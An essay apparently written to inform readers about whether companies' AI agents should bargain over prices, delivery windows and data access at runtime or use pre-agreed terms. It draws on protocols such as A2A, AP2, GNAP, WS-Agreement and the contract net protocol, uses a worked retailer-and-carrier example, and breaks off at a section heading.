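# Should AI Agents Negotiate the Terms of Their Own Cross-Organisation Interactions?

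## The choice between fixed terms and bargaining at runtime

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks for somebody without asking for approval at each step. It can search, place orders, operate other software and write messages. Sometimes the software it deals with is another organisation's agent. The two organisations then need terms that set out what each agent may see, what one side pays, when the work is due, and what happens if it isn't done.

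People can settle those terms beforehand, in a contract or a price list, or the agents can bargain over them at runtime, when one agent requests something from the other. The choice arises separately for each term, so two organisations may sensibly make one choice for the price and another for access to a database.

A retailer, for example, might use an outside carrier to move goods from its warehouse to its shops. The retailer's purchasing agent books each delivery with the carrier's agent, and the two have four terms to settle: read access to the carrier's tracking data, the window in which the van must arrive, the price, and the compensation the carrier pays for lateness. The retailer and the carrier are the principals, the organisations the agents act for. The carrier and its agent are the retailer's counterpart.

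### Four arrangements

Under fixed terms, also called a pre-agreed contract, the retailer and the carrier agree on every term before their agents interact. A yearly contract might set a price of $80 per delivery, a two-hour delivery window, read access to the tracking records of the retailer's own goods, and a $10 refund for each hour of delay. The agents only place and confirm orders. A fixed term can also be a formula, such as a clause that ties the price to a diesel index, so that the price can change every week without the agents negotiating it.

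A menu of terms is a published set of offers that an agent may choose from but not change. The carrier might list a two-hour window at $80 and delivery at any time that day at $62. Most shops already sell from a menu with one offer per product. Agents Unleashed's *Where Agents Make the Deal*, an essay on commerce between agents, gives the mundane reason that accounting, tax and tills are easier to run when the price is a single field in a table.

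In bounded bargaining, the agents negotiate a few named terms at runtime, within ranges set by a pre-agreed contract. The contract might fix access and compensation, allow any price from $55 to $95, and offer a choice of three delivery windows. Both sides know those ranges. Each agent also has a mandate from its own principal that limits what it may agree to, and the counterpart normally doesn't see it. For example, the retailer may have told its agent to stop at $85.

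In open bargaining, agents can negotiate every term, usually in free text. The retailer's agent could offer next month's sales forecast in return for a lower price, or the carrier's agent could ask to drop compensation. Some of these trades will be good ones that nobody thought of when drafting a contract, but others will give away things the principal would never have offered.

One deal can mix these arrangements, which is useful because mistakes on some terms are harder to undo than on others. A bad price costs the retailer a known sum on one delivery. If the carrier's agent grants too much access to the carrier's data, the retailer can copy the data and keep the copy even after the access is corrected. However, agents can't trade a fixed term for a concession on another. Once the contract fixes compensation for late delivery at $10 an hour, a carrier that is very sure of its punctuality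 can't offer $30 an hour in exchange for a higher price.

### Price, surplus and private information

Suppose a delivery costs the carrier $60 and the retailer would pay at most $100 for it. These figures are their reservation values, the worst price each side will accept. At its reservation value, a side is as well off as it would be with no deal, so at $60 the carrier does as well as if the van had stayed in the yard. Reservation values therefore depend on each side's alternatives. If the carrier could instead make $15 of profit using the same van for another customer, it should refuse anything under $75.

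At a price *p*, the carrier gains *p* − 60 and the retailer gains 100 − *p*. These gains always add up to $40, which is the surplus, the total value the deal creates compared with no deal. Any price from $60 to $100 is individually rational, meaning that it leaves neither party worse off than having no deal. Within that range, the price only divides the surplus, so a higher price benefits the carrier at the retailer's expense.

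Only the carrier knows that its cost is $60, and only the retailer knows that its limit is $100. Economists call this private information, and each side has a motive to misstate it. If the retailer's agent convinces the carrier's agent that its limit is $70, it will pay at most $70. But if the carrier's agent also bluffs, claiming a cost of $85 while the retailer's agent claims a limit of $80, no price seems to suit both, and the agents may walk away from a deal worth $40. A contract that fixes the price at $80 removes this risk for every delivery it covers, because neither agent can gain by bluffing.

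The picture changes when the agents can also discuss the delivery window. A wider window lets the carrier combine trips, which lowers its cost, while the retailer has to keep staff waiting, which lowers what the delivery is worth to it. With invented but plausible figures:

| Delivery window | Cost to the carrier | Worth to the retailer | Surplus | Individually rational prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
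| Two hours | $60 | $100 | $40 | $60 to $100 |
| Any time that day | $35 | $90 | $55 | $35 to $90 |
| Any time that week | $30 | $55 | $25 | $30 to $55 |

Moving from two hours to a whole day saves the carrier $25 and costs the retailer $10, so the surplus grows by $15. If the price also falls from $80 to $62, the carrier's gain rises from $20 to $27 and the retailer's from $20 to $28. Bargaining over price alone could not make both better off. Extending to a whole week reduces the surplus, because the carrier saves only another $5 while the retailer loses $35.

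People drafting a yearly contract could find this trade too, so it doesn't justify bargaining at runtime. The case for runtime bargaining depends on the figures changing. If the shop can receive goods only before noon on some Fridays, for example, a whole-day window is then worth $50 to the retailer. The surplus from that window drops to $15, compared with $40 for the two-hour one. A contract that fixed the whole-day window would waste $25 on each such Friday, though it might still be individually rational over the year.

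Even here, the retailer's agent can use its private information without revealing it or bargaining. It only needs to choose from the two-line menu above, $80 for two hours or $62 for the day. On an ordinary day, the two-hour option would gain it $20 and the whole-day option $28, so it chooses the whole day. On a bad Friday, the two-hour option would still gain it $20 but the whole-day option would lose it $12, so it chooses the two hours.

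The menu is imperfect because the discount for the wider window is $18, while the carrier saves $25. On a day when the wider window costs the retailer $20, its agent will choose the two-hour window, although the whole-day window would have added $5 to the surplus. A discount of exactly $25 would fix this, but the carrier would then make the same $20 on either window and so have little reason to offer the choice. The menu is also out of date whenever the carrier's costs change, until the carrier publishes a new one.

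Bargaining adds the most when each side learns something relevant after the contract is signed and the right trade depends on what both have learned. The added value must still exceed the cost of bargaining, and a gain of $5 on one van may not.

### Supplier negotiation in 2026

Large companies already use software to bargain with suppliers, usually within set limits. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes three stages. In the assisted stage, the software drafts terms and flags risks but sends nothing to the other side. Semi-autonomous systems can accept pre-approved clauses or adjust a price within a set range, but people make the critical decisions. At the shipping company Maersk, for example, a human expert approves the final agreement. Fully autonomous systems run a negotiation from start to finish. The paper's example is Walmart's system, which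 settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval.

Even that last stage operates "within guardrails", so it is bounded bargaining. Another of their cases is closer to open bargaining. The chip maker Advanced Micro Devices uses a tool from the company Luminance that marks up the free text of legal contracts by itself, but the contracts are routine ones such as non-disclosure agreements.

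Walmart's system comes from Pactum, which sells negotiating agents. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart has deployed it at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) says the resulting terms are binding. The agents trade one term for another, much as in the delivery example. Pactum's *Capture savings* describes offers of early-payment discounts or volume commitments in return for different payment terms.

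Few results have been published relative to the scale of deployment. Pactum reports that 82% of Walmart suppliers preferred its agent to a human negotiator. An older FOX Business report, *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, put the share at roughly 75% and relayed Pactum's statement that Walmart had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously, for an average saving of 3%. Most of these figures come from a vendor describing its own product, and a supplier can enjoy negotiating with an agent and still get a poor deal. The surveys also differ from the example because the suppliers were people, so only one side used an agent.

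Comparing bargaining agents with human buyers can also mislead. Companies do not negotiate with the vast majority of their suppliers because they lack the staff, according to a June 2026 Procurement Magazine interview about Pactum. For those suppliers, the alternative to a bargaining agent was the existing terms.

Walmart's own account of its agent strategy, Walmart (2025), is more cautious. It covers shopping assistants, merchandising and software development, but not supplier negotiation. On autonomy, the company commits only to evaluating which actions suit agents and which still need human approval.

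Although Walmart bargains at runtime when it buys, it prefers to set the terms in advance when other people's agents shop with it. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, an Agent Gateway and a new set of AI agent terms. Customers can require approval for every purchase or let an agent buy up to a spending limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Amazon, by contrast, blocks third-party agents, the same article notes.

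Deals with an agent on each side are rarer. At a conference in Moscow in November 2026, an agent for the Russian fertiliser company PhosAgro bought 100 tons of reagent from an agent for India's Pharcos for more than 30 million rupees, about $322,600. Chugueva (2026) reports in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* that the agents negotiated and executed the deal themselves on a platform owned by the Russian bank Sber, which also hosted the conference. This single showcase establishes that two companies' agents can close a sizeable purchase, but not how good the terms were. Most of what researchers know about agents bargaining with agents comes from experiments.

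### What A2A and AP2 leave to the companies

Google started two open standards that provide much of the infrastructure for such deals. Agent2Agent (A2A) handles messages between agents, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent prove that it is authorised to pay. Neither includes a procedure for bargaining.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces A2A to four objects. An agent card is a file at a fixed web address that describes what an agent can do, how to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. A message carries text, files or structured data, and an artifact is the task's output. The standard treats the counterpart as opaque. The retailer's agent sees the carrier's card and the progress of its task but not its memory, tools or plans, so the carrier's $60 stays private.

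In A2A, a task can be submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, or it can be waiting for input or authorisation. There is no state for an open offer or a counter-offer. The word "negotiate" is used around A2A only in a technical sense. In version 1.0, agents settle which version of the protocol to use, and an earlier specification, Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, describes negotiating whether to exchange text, files or structured data. An A2A message could contain the line "price: 80", but the two companies would have to agree elsewhere on whether that line binds the carrier, and for how long. Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer quoted in The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), calls A2A "the syntactic layer" and expects richer semantics to follow.

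AP2 starts from the principal's limits. In AP2, a Mandate is a signed digital record of what an agent is authorised to buy or pay for. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how this works when no person is present at the purchase. The user first approves a set of constraints and signs them along with a key that belongs to the agent. The agent assembles a purchase, and the merchant signs its exact contents and price. The agent then signs a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, both tied to the signed purchase by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the user's constraints, and the issuer of the payment credential checks the Payment Mandate. Each side gets receipts it can use as evidence in a dispute.

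If the retailer signs a ceiling of $100, this mechanism stops its agent from paying more, but the agent can still pay $99 to a carrier that would have accepted $62. The mechanism may even weaken the retailer's position slightly. The carrier, as the merchant, has to evaluate the checkout constraints, so it would learn of any price ceiling among them once the first deal closed and could use it when negotiating the second.

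AP2's overview lists price negotiation among agents' future tasks, but the specification excludes catalogues, changes to a checkout and delegation from one shopping agent to another. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe AP2 as a specialised payment layer, with a separate standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, handling the wider purchase.

A2A is also further along in adoption than AP2. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that it is in production use in supply chains and financial services. In July, Lumar (2026), which tracks such standards, rated AP2 as in early pilots, with no verified third-party production deployment.

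Agents Unleashed proposes a bargaining layer between the two. The agents would first exchange proof of authority and the ranges open to discussion. Each offer would be a signed term sheet with an expiry date, and each counter-offer would list only the changes from the last one. Negotiations would have limits on rounds and time, and would end with a standard code such as deal, no deal, timeout or referral to a human. The essay separates an agent's authority, which the counterpart must be able to verify, from its preferences, which could reveal how much its principal would pay. The scheme has not been tested, and the essay also announces its author's new advisory business in this field.

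Until companies share a layer like this, a retailer and a carrier that want their agents to bargain must first have humans agree on what counts as an offer, when it expires and which agent's signature binds whom.

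## Settling access and permissions

Engineers have tried since the 1990s to let two programs settle access between themselves at the moment of use. They usually called this negotiation, but much of it is matching, in which one program makes a request and the other answers by applying a policy that people wrote earlier. Agents bargain only when they can answer a proposal with a different proposal and the result depends on what they choose to concede. If the carrier's agent only matches requests, the carrier can work out beforehand everything the agent could grant.

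### Trust negotiation between strangers

Suppose the retailer wants read access to the tracking records of a carrier it has never dealt with. Neither company has a record of the other, so they can't use a password or customer number. *Automated Trust Negotiation* (Winsborough, Seamons and Jones, 2000) proposed that the two agents show each other credentials instead. A credential is a statement about its owner, digitally signed by an issuer, such as a trade association's statement that a firm is a licensed carrier. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the signature.

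Some credentials are themselves sensitive, so each has its own policy listing what the other side must show before the agent discloses it. With invented credentials, an exchange over the tracking records could take four messages:

1. The retailer's agent requests read access and attaches the retailer's company registration, which anyone may see.
2. The carrier's agent sends the carrier's freight licence, which its policy releases to any registered company, and states that access to the records requires a recent security audit.
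3. The retailer's agent sends its audit certificate, which its policy releases only to licensed carriers.
4. The carrier's agent checks the certificate and grants read access.

Each disclosure meets the condition for the next. The exchange can start only because the retailer has something it will show to anyone. If each company refused to show any credentials until the other had shown some, the agents would deadlock.

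Winsborough and colleagues analysed two strategies. An eager agent sends every credential as soon as its policy allows, without waiting for a request. This succeeds whenever success is possible, but it usually discloses more than the deal requires. A parsimonious agent exchanges requests first and then discloses only what was requested. In their worked example, a small manufacturer wants to ship five tons of cargo from Hong Kong to Vancouver. The eager exchange takes six steps and the parsimonious one takes eight. Both disclose the same seven credentials because this deal requires all of them.

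A parsimonious agent can also leak information, because a refusal can reveal what it is trying to hide. Suppose that in the second message the carrier's agent asks for the retailer's licence to store controlled medicines. The retailer's policy releases that licence only to carriers with a certificate for secure transport, so its agent replies by asking for the certificate. A retailer without the licence would have no reason to ask. A thief posing as a carrier would never see the licence, but could infer from the reply that the warehouse probably holds controlled medicines.

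The retailer could instruct its agent to reply the same way whether or not the retailer holds the licence. That works only if retailers that don't sell medicines do the same, and they have little reason to. The eager strategy avoids hinting at credentials to counterparts who don't qualify to see them, because the agent gives no sign of a credential until the other side has satisfied the policy for it. However, it shows more documents than necessary to counterparts who do qualify.

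The parsimonious strategy also depends on what the paper calls bargaining "in good faith". When the carrier's agent asks for a document before releasing its own, the retailer's agent has to assume that the carrier's agent will then release its document, because nothing in the procedure forces it to.

This process matches the two companies' policies. Those policies determine which exchanges can succeed, and the agents' strategies affect only the order and number of disclosures. The carrier's agent cannot offer a day's access in place of a year's.

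The prototype took 8 to 14 seconds to complete a successful exchange on a 400 MHz desktop computer, and most of that time went on checking credentials against policies. It could not yet make an agent prove that a credential was its own. Two years later, *Towards Practical Automated Trust Negotiation* criticised existing work for unrealistic assumptions about how companies write and store credentials. Winsborough and Li (2006) could cite a growing body of work on the idea, which was still mainly a research topic.

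### How P3P lost its negotiation

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) got much further. It was a standard format for websites to state what they did with visitors' data, so that a browser could read the statement and act on the visitor's preferences. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, officially launched the project in May 1997.

Early designs of P3P included bargaining. In March 1998, W3C (1998) published a protocol note with one scenario in which the user accepts or declines the site's proposal and another in which the user makes a counter-proposal. W3C's (1998) specification draft that November still had a section on negotiation messages. By February 2000 the emphasis had moved to informing people. That month's draft (W3C, 2000) described P3P as a way for users to learn about a site's privacy policy before releasing information. It had no mechanism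 for transferring personal data or for making a site follow its policy.

Lorrie Cranor, who took part in the work, recalled in her 2002 conference paper *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities* that many participants had first imagined websites and browsers haggling through a series of offers and counter-offers. The designers replaced this with a single round, in which the site made all its offers at the start and the browser could pick one. Later they removed negotiation altogether.

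The working group dropped negotiation for practical reasons. Without it, a site could publish its policy from an ordinary web server without special software. Browser makers could show users the policy in readable form without programming the browser to reach an agreement. The group also dropped automatic data transfer, for both technical and policy reasons. The European Commission had worried that browsers might hand over data without the user's consent.

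P3P could still match a site's policy with a user's preferences. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 could compare the two to decide whether to block cookies. AT&T's Privacy Bird, an add-on for the same browser, displayed a green bird if the policy matched the user's preferences, a red one if it didn't, and a yellow one if the site had no P3P policy. About 100 companies and organisations added P3P to their sites in 2000 and 2001.

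P3P's designers removed negotiation because they found it too burdensome, but adoption of the simpler standard still stalled. In November 2006, W3C stopped work on version 1.1 for lack of "momentum for implementations", although the working group considered it ready (W3C, 2006). P3P is therefore weaker evidence against negotiation than it first appears. A site could also state one policy and follow another, and negotiating the wording would not have fixed that.

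### Templates and counter-offers in WS-Agreement

WS-Agreement did the opposite, starting without negotiation and adding it later. The Open Grid Forum, a standards body for organisations that share computing resources, designed it for agreements between a service provider and a customer. The provider publishes a template describing the service and the permitted choices. WSAG4J's *Agreement Template Creation*, a guide to software that implements the standard, explains that the provider can specify which terms an offer must contain and which values they may take.

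The customer fills in the template, choosing from a sometimes very long menu of terms, and sends it back as an offer, which the provider accepts or rejects. If the provider needs time, the agreement is pending until it becomes either "observed" (accepted) or "rejected", according to WSAG4J's *WS-Agreement Overview*. The basic standard has no counter-offers, so a customer whose offer is rejected has to guess what the provider would have accepted.

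The basic WS-Agreement standard, unlike trust negotiation, found users. *Extending WS-Agreement with Multi-round Negotiation Capability* (Rumpl, Wäldrich and Ziegler, 2010) described it as widely used, but reported that the lack of negotiation limited some applications and prevented others. This is evidence against a general preference for fixed menus, because people who had a working menu wanted more than it offered.

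The Open Grid Forum added negotiation as a separate layer on top of WS-Agreement. *WS-Agreement Version Negotiation 1.0* (Waeldrich, 2010) gives the example of a customer who asks for 128 computers with 8 GB of memory each. The provider doesn't have that many free, so it offers 96 of them plus 32 with 6 GB, at a lower price. The customer can take the whole package, or reserve only the 96 and buy the rest elsewhere. Each offer states which terms are open and what values a counter-offer may contain, and the parties can limit the number of rounds. The negotiated terms become binding only when the customer submits them as an ordinary WS-Agreement offer and the provider accepts it.

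The Open Grid Forum published this extension for bounded bargaining as a separate specification, GFD.193. StandICT.eu's *WS-Agreement Negotiation Version 1.0* lists it as covering both new agreements and changes to existing ones. The wide use that Rumpl and colleagues report is of the basic standard, not the extension. The example also concerns capacity, since the customer and the provider bargain over how many machines to reserve and at what price, not over whether the customer may use them at all.

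### GNAP and the right to ask again

The Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP) is a current internet standard for giving a program limited access on somebody's behalf. Richer and Imbault published it in October 2024 as RFC 9635, part of the main series of internet specifications. It does much of what OAuth 2.0 does, but is incompatible with that older protocol, which is behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens.

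In the delivery example, the retailer's agent would send its request to the carrier's authorization server, the program that issues access tokens. A token is a piece of data that the agent presents whenever it reads the records. The request starts in the *processing* state, while the server checks whether somebody must approve it. If so, the request becomes *pending*, and the server issues no token until the carrier decides. Once the request is *approved*, the server can issue the token. A *finalized* request is permanently closed, and an agent that still needs access must submit a new one.

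The carrier's decision can come from a person or from rules it set beforehand. If the carrier refuses a request, the server can leave it open so that the agent can change it. For example, if the retailer's agent is refused permission to read and write tracking records, it can amend the request to reading alone, and the carrier may then approve it. Once an agent has access, the server can issue a narrower token without asking anyone if the agent gives up write access, but it may need the carrier's approval to add write access.

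Despite its name, GNAP is closer to matching requests against rules than to bargaining. The agent can revise its request, but the protocol has no step for offering a payment or a promise in return for broader access. The approval step is still useful because a request that fits no rule can go to a person instead of failing.

### Contracts in the Dataspace Protocol

A data space lets organisations share data while controlling how others may use it. The Dataspace Protocol specifies how they publish data, agree on terms and obtain access. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Dataspace Protocol 2025.03 Progress Review* (2025) set out a plan to submit the protocol to the international standards body ISO, and Eclipse Foundation (2025) declared version 2025-1 stable.

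A negotiation under this protocol moves through named states. The carrier, as the data provider, lists an offer, such as letting customers read tracking records for 30 days. When the retailer's agent sends a request based on that offer, the negotiation is REQUESTED. The carrier's agent can reply with its own offer, which moves it to OFFERED, and the retailer's agent can agree, which moves it to ACCEPTED. The carrier's agent then sends the contract (AGREED), the retailer's agent confirms it (VERIFIED), and the carrier's agent closes the process (FINALIZED). Either side can end it early (TERMINATED). Both must keep the same record of the current state, and the International Data Spaces Association's *Specification* requires them to terminate the negotiation and start again if their records differ.

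The two sides can bargain over the terms. The International Data Spaces Association's *Contract Negotiation* lets the retailer's request differ from the published offer, perhaps by asking for 90 days instead of 30. *Contract Offer Message*, part of a NATO profile of the protocol, lets a provider answer a request with an offer.

The protocol doesn't specify how an agent should choose its next offer, and an implementer can leave out any method for doing so. Dataloft's *Contract negotiation* describes software that consults a separate policy service at each change of state and gets back either accept or reject. Two agents running this software could pass through all the states of a negotiation without bargaining. A company that joins a data space should therefore check how its software handles a request that differs from the offer.

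### Bargaining over network services

Network operators have stronger reasons to bargain, because their spare capacity changes from minute to minute. *Dynamic Service Negotiation* (Boucadair, Jacquenet and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol for this purpose. It contrasts a "frozen" model, in which the customer picks from a catalogue, with one in which the provider can make counter-proposals, such as offering 80 Mbps to a customer who asked for 100. The paper names five earlier proposals for negotiating network services and explains that creating a new protocol was easier than repairing them. It is an informational document, not an official internet standard.

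In June 2026, three engineers at Huawei proposed having AI agents negotiate the terms of network service. In *Dynamic Network-as-a-Service Life-Cycle Automation Using End-to-End Agent Negotiation*, Janz, Rahimi and Yu (2026) argue that a fixed contract is the wrong model for a customer whose needs change continuously. In their design, the customer's agent states the bandwidth, delay and reliability the customer needs, and the operator's agent quotes a price that rises as capacity gets scarce. The agents can exchange counter-offers, and they can reopen the deal while the service is running.

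One example is a trading firm that copies data between two sites when energy prices jump. Its risk data must arrive quickly, so the firm's agent pays for the shortest route. A less urgent copying job takes a longer, cheaper route. If the operator forecasts that a congested route will soon exceed its promised delay, the agents can agree on a different route and a higher grade of service, then return to the lower grade once the congestion clears.

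The agents do bargain here, but only within limits. The firm signs a statement of how much its agent may spend, on what kind of work and during what period, much like a mandate in AP2. The operator checks the signature, the expiry date and the agent's identity before it quotes anything. Ordinary programs with fixed rules then block any deal outside the limits, whatever the language model produces. Even in this design, the agents negotiate the price and quality of a service that one company is already entitled to buy from the other, not their own authority to deal.

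The design also leaks information, as trust negotiation does. Every price the customer's agent accepts or refuses adds to the operator's record of how much the customer will pay. Janz and colleagues treat this record as commercially sensitive and call for rules on its disclosure, but the operator already has it when setting the next price. They present the scheme as a research direction rather than a worked-out specification, and give no test results.

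### The case for policy, and where it is weakest

In these systems, people have wanted bargaining mainly for quantities, such as machines, bandwidth and price, and have mostly settled on matching for permission itself. That pattern alone doesn't prove matching is better, because some of the reasons for it are out of date. W3C's working group removed negotiation partly so that websites wouldn't have to install special software, but companies that already run agents on language models have software that can read and write counter-proposals. If the extra software were the only objection to negotiation, the case against it would now be much weaker.

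Another objection is that in bargaining it makes sense to open by asking for more than one needs, which is riskier with permissions than with prices. If the retailer's agent opens with a price of $55, the retailer saves some money if the carrier accepts and loses little if it refuses. But if the retailer's agent opens by requesting write access to every tracking record and the carrier's agent agrees, the retailer gets access it has no use for, and anyone who breaks into its agent gets that access too. An agent that starts with a broad request and narrows it after each refusal will tend to end up with the broadest access the carrier would tolerate, while good security practice is to grant the narrowest access that does the job.

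The deal may also harm someone outside it. The carrier's records may cover goods belonging to its other customers, including the retailer's competitors. The carrier's agent could let the retailer see those records in exchange for a higher price, which would benefit both negotiating parties at the other customers' expense. A policy that limits each customer to records of its own goods prevents this, and the carrier can test the policy before any agent uses it. It is much harder to test everything a language model might concede in conversation, especially when the counterpart may be trying to manipulate it.

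The best argument for bargaining over access is that it can meet needs nobody foresaw. Klenk (2012), in *Bilateral and Multilateral Negotiation for Agreement Discovery and Formation*, calls policy matching efficient but points out that it can find only agreements already contained in the policies. Klenk proposes instead that the parties take turns stating what they can offer and what they want in return, building a tree of possible agreements. The promoters of trust negotiation also had unexpected situations in mind. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes organisations that must form coalitions quickly to deal with unforeseen needs and opportunities.

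Such a need could easily arise between the retailer and the carrier. Suppose a refrigerated van breaks down at three in the morning carrying $20,000 of chilled food. The retailer needs the van's temperature log to tell whether the food is safe to sell, but the access policy covers only location records. If the carrier's agent can only match requests against the policy, it will refuse, and the retailer may throw away good food. An agent able to bargain might instead offer the last six hours of readings from that van, on condition that the retailer use them only to check the food. This could save the retailer's stock and help the carrier avoid a claim for compensation.

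The carrier can get most of this benefit without letting its agent grant new kinds of access. The two agents could work out the proposal and leave it for a person to approve, as GNAP's pending state allows. The carrier could also write its policy more broadly, to let any customer see sensor readings about its own goods for up to a day. That rule would cover the breakdown even if nobody had thought of breakdowns when writing it.

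Some urgent requests will still fall outside every rule and arrive when nobody is awake to approve them. For those, the carrier has to weigh the occasional lost load against the risk that its agent will give data to someone with a false story. The retailer's agent's message about the van may be true, but the carrier's agent has to judge that from a message a thief could also send.

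## Assigning work: the contract net protocol and its repairs

With access settled, the retailer must still choose who makes each delivery. If it works with four carriers, the cheapest for each job depends on where their vans are going that day, which only the carriers know. In the contract net protocol, an agent with work to hand out announces it, collects bids and awards the job to a bidder. Smith (1980) designed the protocol in *The Contract Net Protocol* for computers working on the same problem. Companies can use it too, but they have to add a way of pricing bids and a penalty for dropping out.

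### From announcement to report

Smith's example is a network of computers, or nodes, that maps vehicle traffic across a large area. Some nodes have sensors but little processing power, while others can process data but have no sensors. The processing nodes need sensor nodes to supply them, and the sensor nodes need somewhere to send their data. Nodes with work to hand out therefore have to find idle nodes suited to it. Smith called this the connection problem. A central scheduler could match them, but it would become a bottleneck, and if it failed the whole network would stop.

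In a contract net, the node that has a task acts as its manager, and the node that takes it on is the contractor. These roles last only for that task. A contractor can split its task, announce the parts and become the manager for those. The manager starts with a task announcement, which has four main parts:

| Part | Purpose | Smith's example | A delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility specification | Who may bid | Nodes in area A that have a sensor | Carriers licensed for chilled food |
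| Task abstraction | A short description, so that bidders can compare jobs | Collect signals for a manager at a stated position | Twelve pallets from the warehouse to a shop |
| Bid specification | What a bid must contain | The bidder's position and the name and type of each sensor | Price and arrival time |
| Expiration time | Deadline for bids | 17:30 on 28 February 1979 | Noon today |

Each eligible node ranks the announcements it has received. The sensor nodes rank the nearest manager highest, so each waits until just before the deadline of the nearest manager it has heard from, in case a nearer one sends an announcement, and then bids. In Smith's example, node 42 offers three sensors. The manager compares the bids to get a good spread of locations and sensor types, and awards node 42 a contract for two of the three. The contractor does the work and sends a final report with the result,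 sometimes after interim reports. The manager can cancel the contract with a termination message.

If nobody bids, the manager can't tell why. Smith therefore let managers ask for an immediate reply, in which a node can state that it is busy, is ineligible or ranks other tasks higher. A retailer's agent could use the same replies. If every carrier is busy, the agent should try again later, but if every carrier is ineligible, waiting won't help and the retailer may have set its requirements too high. A manager that already knows the right contractor can skip the bidding and send a directed award, which the contractor may refuse.

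The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body for agent software, standardised a slightly modified version of the protocol. In FIPA (2002), the announcement is a "call for proposals", and the manager tells losing bidders that they have lost. Smith had left losing bidders to infer this, to reduce the number of messages. FIPA also published an iterated version, in which the manager can revise its call and ask some bidders for better proposals. That comes close to bounded bargaining, although only the manager can start another round.

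### Bidders with different owners

Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, explicitly assumed "benevolent" nodes that are willing to accommodate one another. Even those nodes can be badly matched. In one of their examples, managers A and B each have a task, and contractors X and Y bid on both. A rates X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8, while B rates X at 0.8 and Y at 0.2, so both managers prefer X. The ratings add up to 1.1 if A gets X and B gets Y, but 1.6 if A gets Y and B gets X.

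Benevolent managers would make that swap if they knew each other's ratings. Two companies would need a reason to, such as payment. If A gives up X, A loses only 0.1 and B gains 0.6, so B could pay A to do so and both would be better off. However, the original contract net has no prices.

This is one of three gaps that arise when the bidders belong to different firms. A sensor node's bid lists facts about itself, but a carrier's bid must also include a price, and Vidal points out in *Contract Net Task Allocation* that the standard protocol has no rule for how much to bid. Bidders may also promise more than they can do. A carrier can offer arrival by noon to win the job, even if its vans are usually late.

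The third gap is that a carrier may drop the job when something better comes along. Bids are binding in both Smith's protocol and FIPA's, but neither sets a penalty for breaking one. Under FIPA's standard, a contractor that doesn't finish only has to send a failure message, and the standard leaves the effects of cancellation to implementers. Smith's managers could also drop contractors, even halfway through a job. That was harmless when contractors had no interests of their own, but a carrier whose van is already on the road will want to be paid.

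### Bidding marginal cost

Sandholm (1993) filled the pricing gap with a system called TRACONET, in which dispatch centres of different transport companies hand deliveries to one another for payment. Each centre starts with its own deliveries and vans, and its agent first plans routes for them. It then works out the marginal cost of a delivery, which is how much the total cost of its routes changes if it adds or removes that delivery. If *f*(*C*) is the cost of the best routes for a centre's current deliveries *C*, then for a delivery, or set of deliveries, *J*:

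- the cost of taking on *J* is *f*(*C* with *J*) − *f*(*C*);
- the saving from giving away *J* is *f*(*C*) − *f*(*C* without *J*).

Suppose carrier A has promised to deliver to a village well off its usual routes, which would add $40 to its costs. Carrier B already has a van going past the village, so the stop would cost it only $15. A's agent announces the delivery with a maximum price of $40, and B's agent bids $15. Any price between the two leaves both carriers better off, with a total surplus of $25. If B makes the delivery at the halfway price of $27.50, each carrier gains $12.50 and the customer still receives the goods.

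Before awarding the delivery, A's agent checks that the delivery would still cost it more than the lowest bid, because its routes may have changed in the meantime. It then tells the losing bidders that they lost, so they can plan without that delivery.

Sandholm tested TRACONET on one week of real vehicle and delivery data from five dispatch centres around Finland, three owned by one company and two by another. The agents ran on separate workstations, and each completed 100 to 200 cycles of bidding, awarding and announcing in half an hour. Sandholm reports considerable savings in transport costs. This is good evidence that companies have deliveries worth trading and that agents can find these trades quickly.

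It is much weaker evidence about how rival companies would behave, because the test agents all calculated their bids by Sandholm's rule. The system set each price halfway between the announced maximum and the bid. With prices set this way, carrier B could bid $35 instead of $15 and receive $37.50, as long as nobody undercut it. Sandholm suggests that paying the winner exactly what it bid would be more realistic, but then an honest bid of $15 would earn B no profit. Marginal cost is therefore B's reservation value, and a self-interested company will usually ask for more.

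Deliveries also affect one another's cost. Suppose carrier A has two deliveries in neighbouring villages. Giving away one saves it only $5, since its van must still make the trip for the other, but giving away both saves $60. Carrier B could take on either for $40 or both for $45. If A's agent announces them one at a time, B won't bid, because its $40 cost exceeds the $5 A would save. If A's agent announces them together, the carriers have a surplus of $15 to share. TRACONET's more refined agents grouped deliveries for this reason, using rules of thumb to choose the groups.

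Pending bids cause a similar problem. While B's agent waits to hear whether it has won one delivery, it doesn't know what routes it will have, so it can't be sure what a second delivery would cost. TRACONET's agents priced each bid as if none of their pending bids would win. When several did win, an agent sometimes had to take a delivery at a loss. When Sandholm instead allowed each agent only one pending bid at a time, every centre's costs fell steadily, but over more cycles. A centre could avoid such losses by basing every bid on its worst-case cost, but those bids would take longer to calculate and, being higher, would win fewer jobs.

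### Leaving for a set penalty

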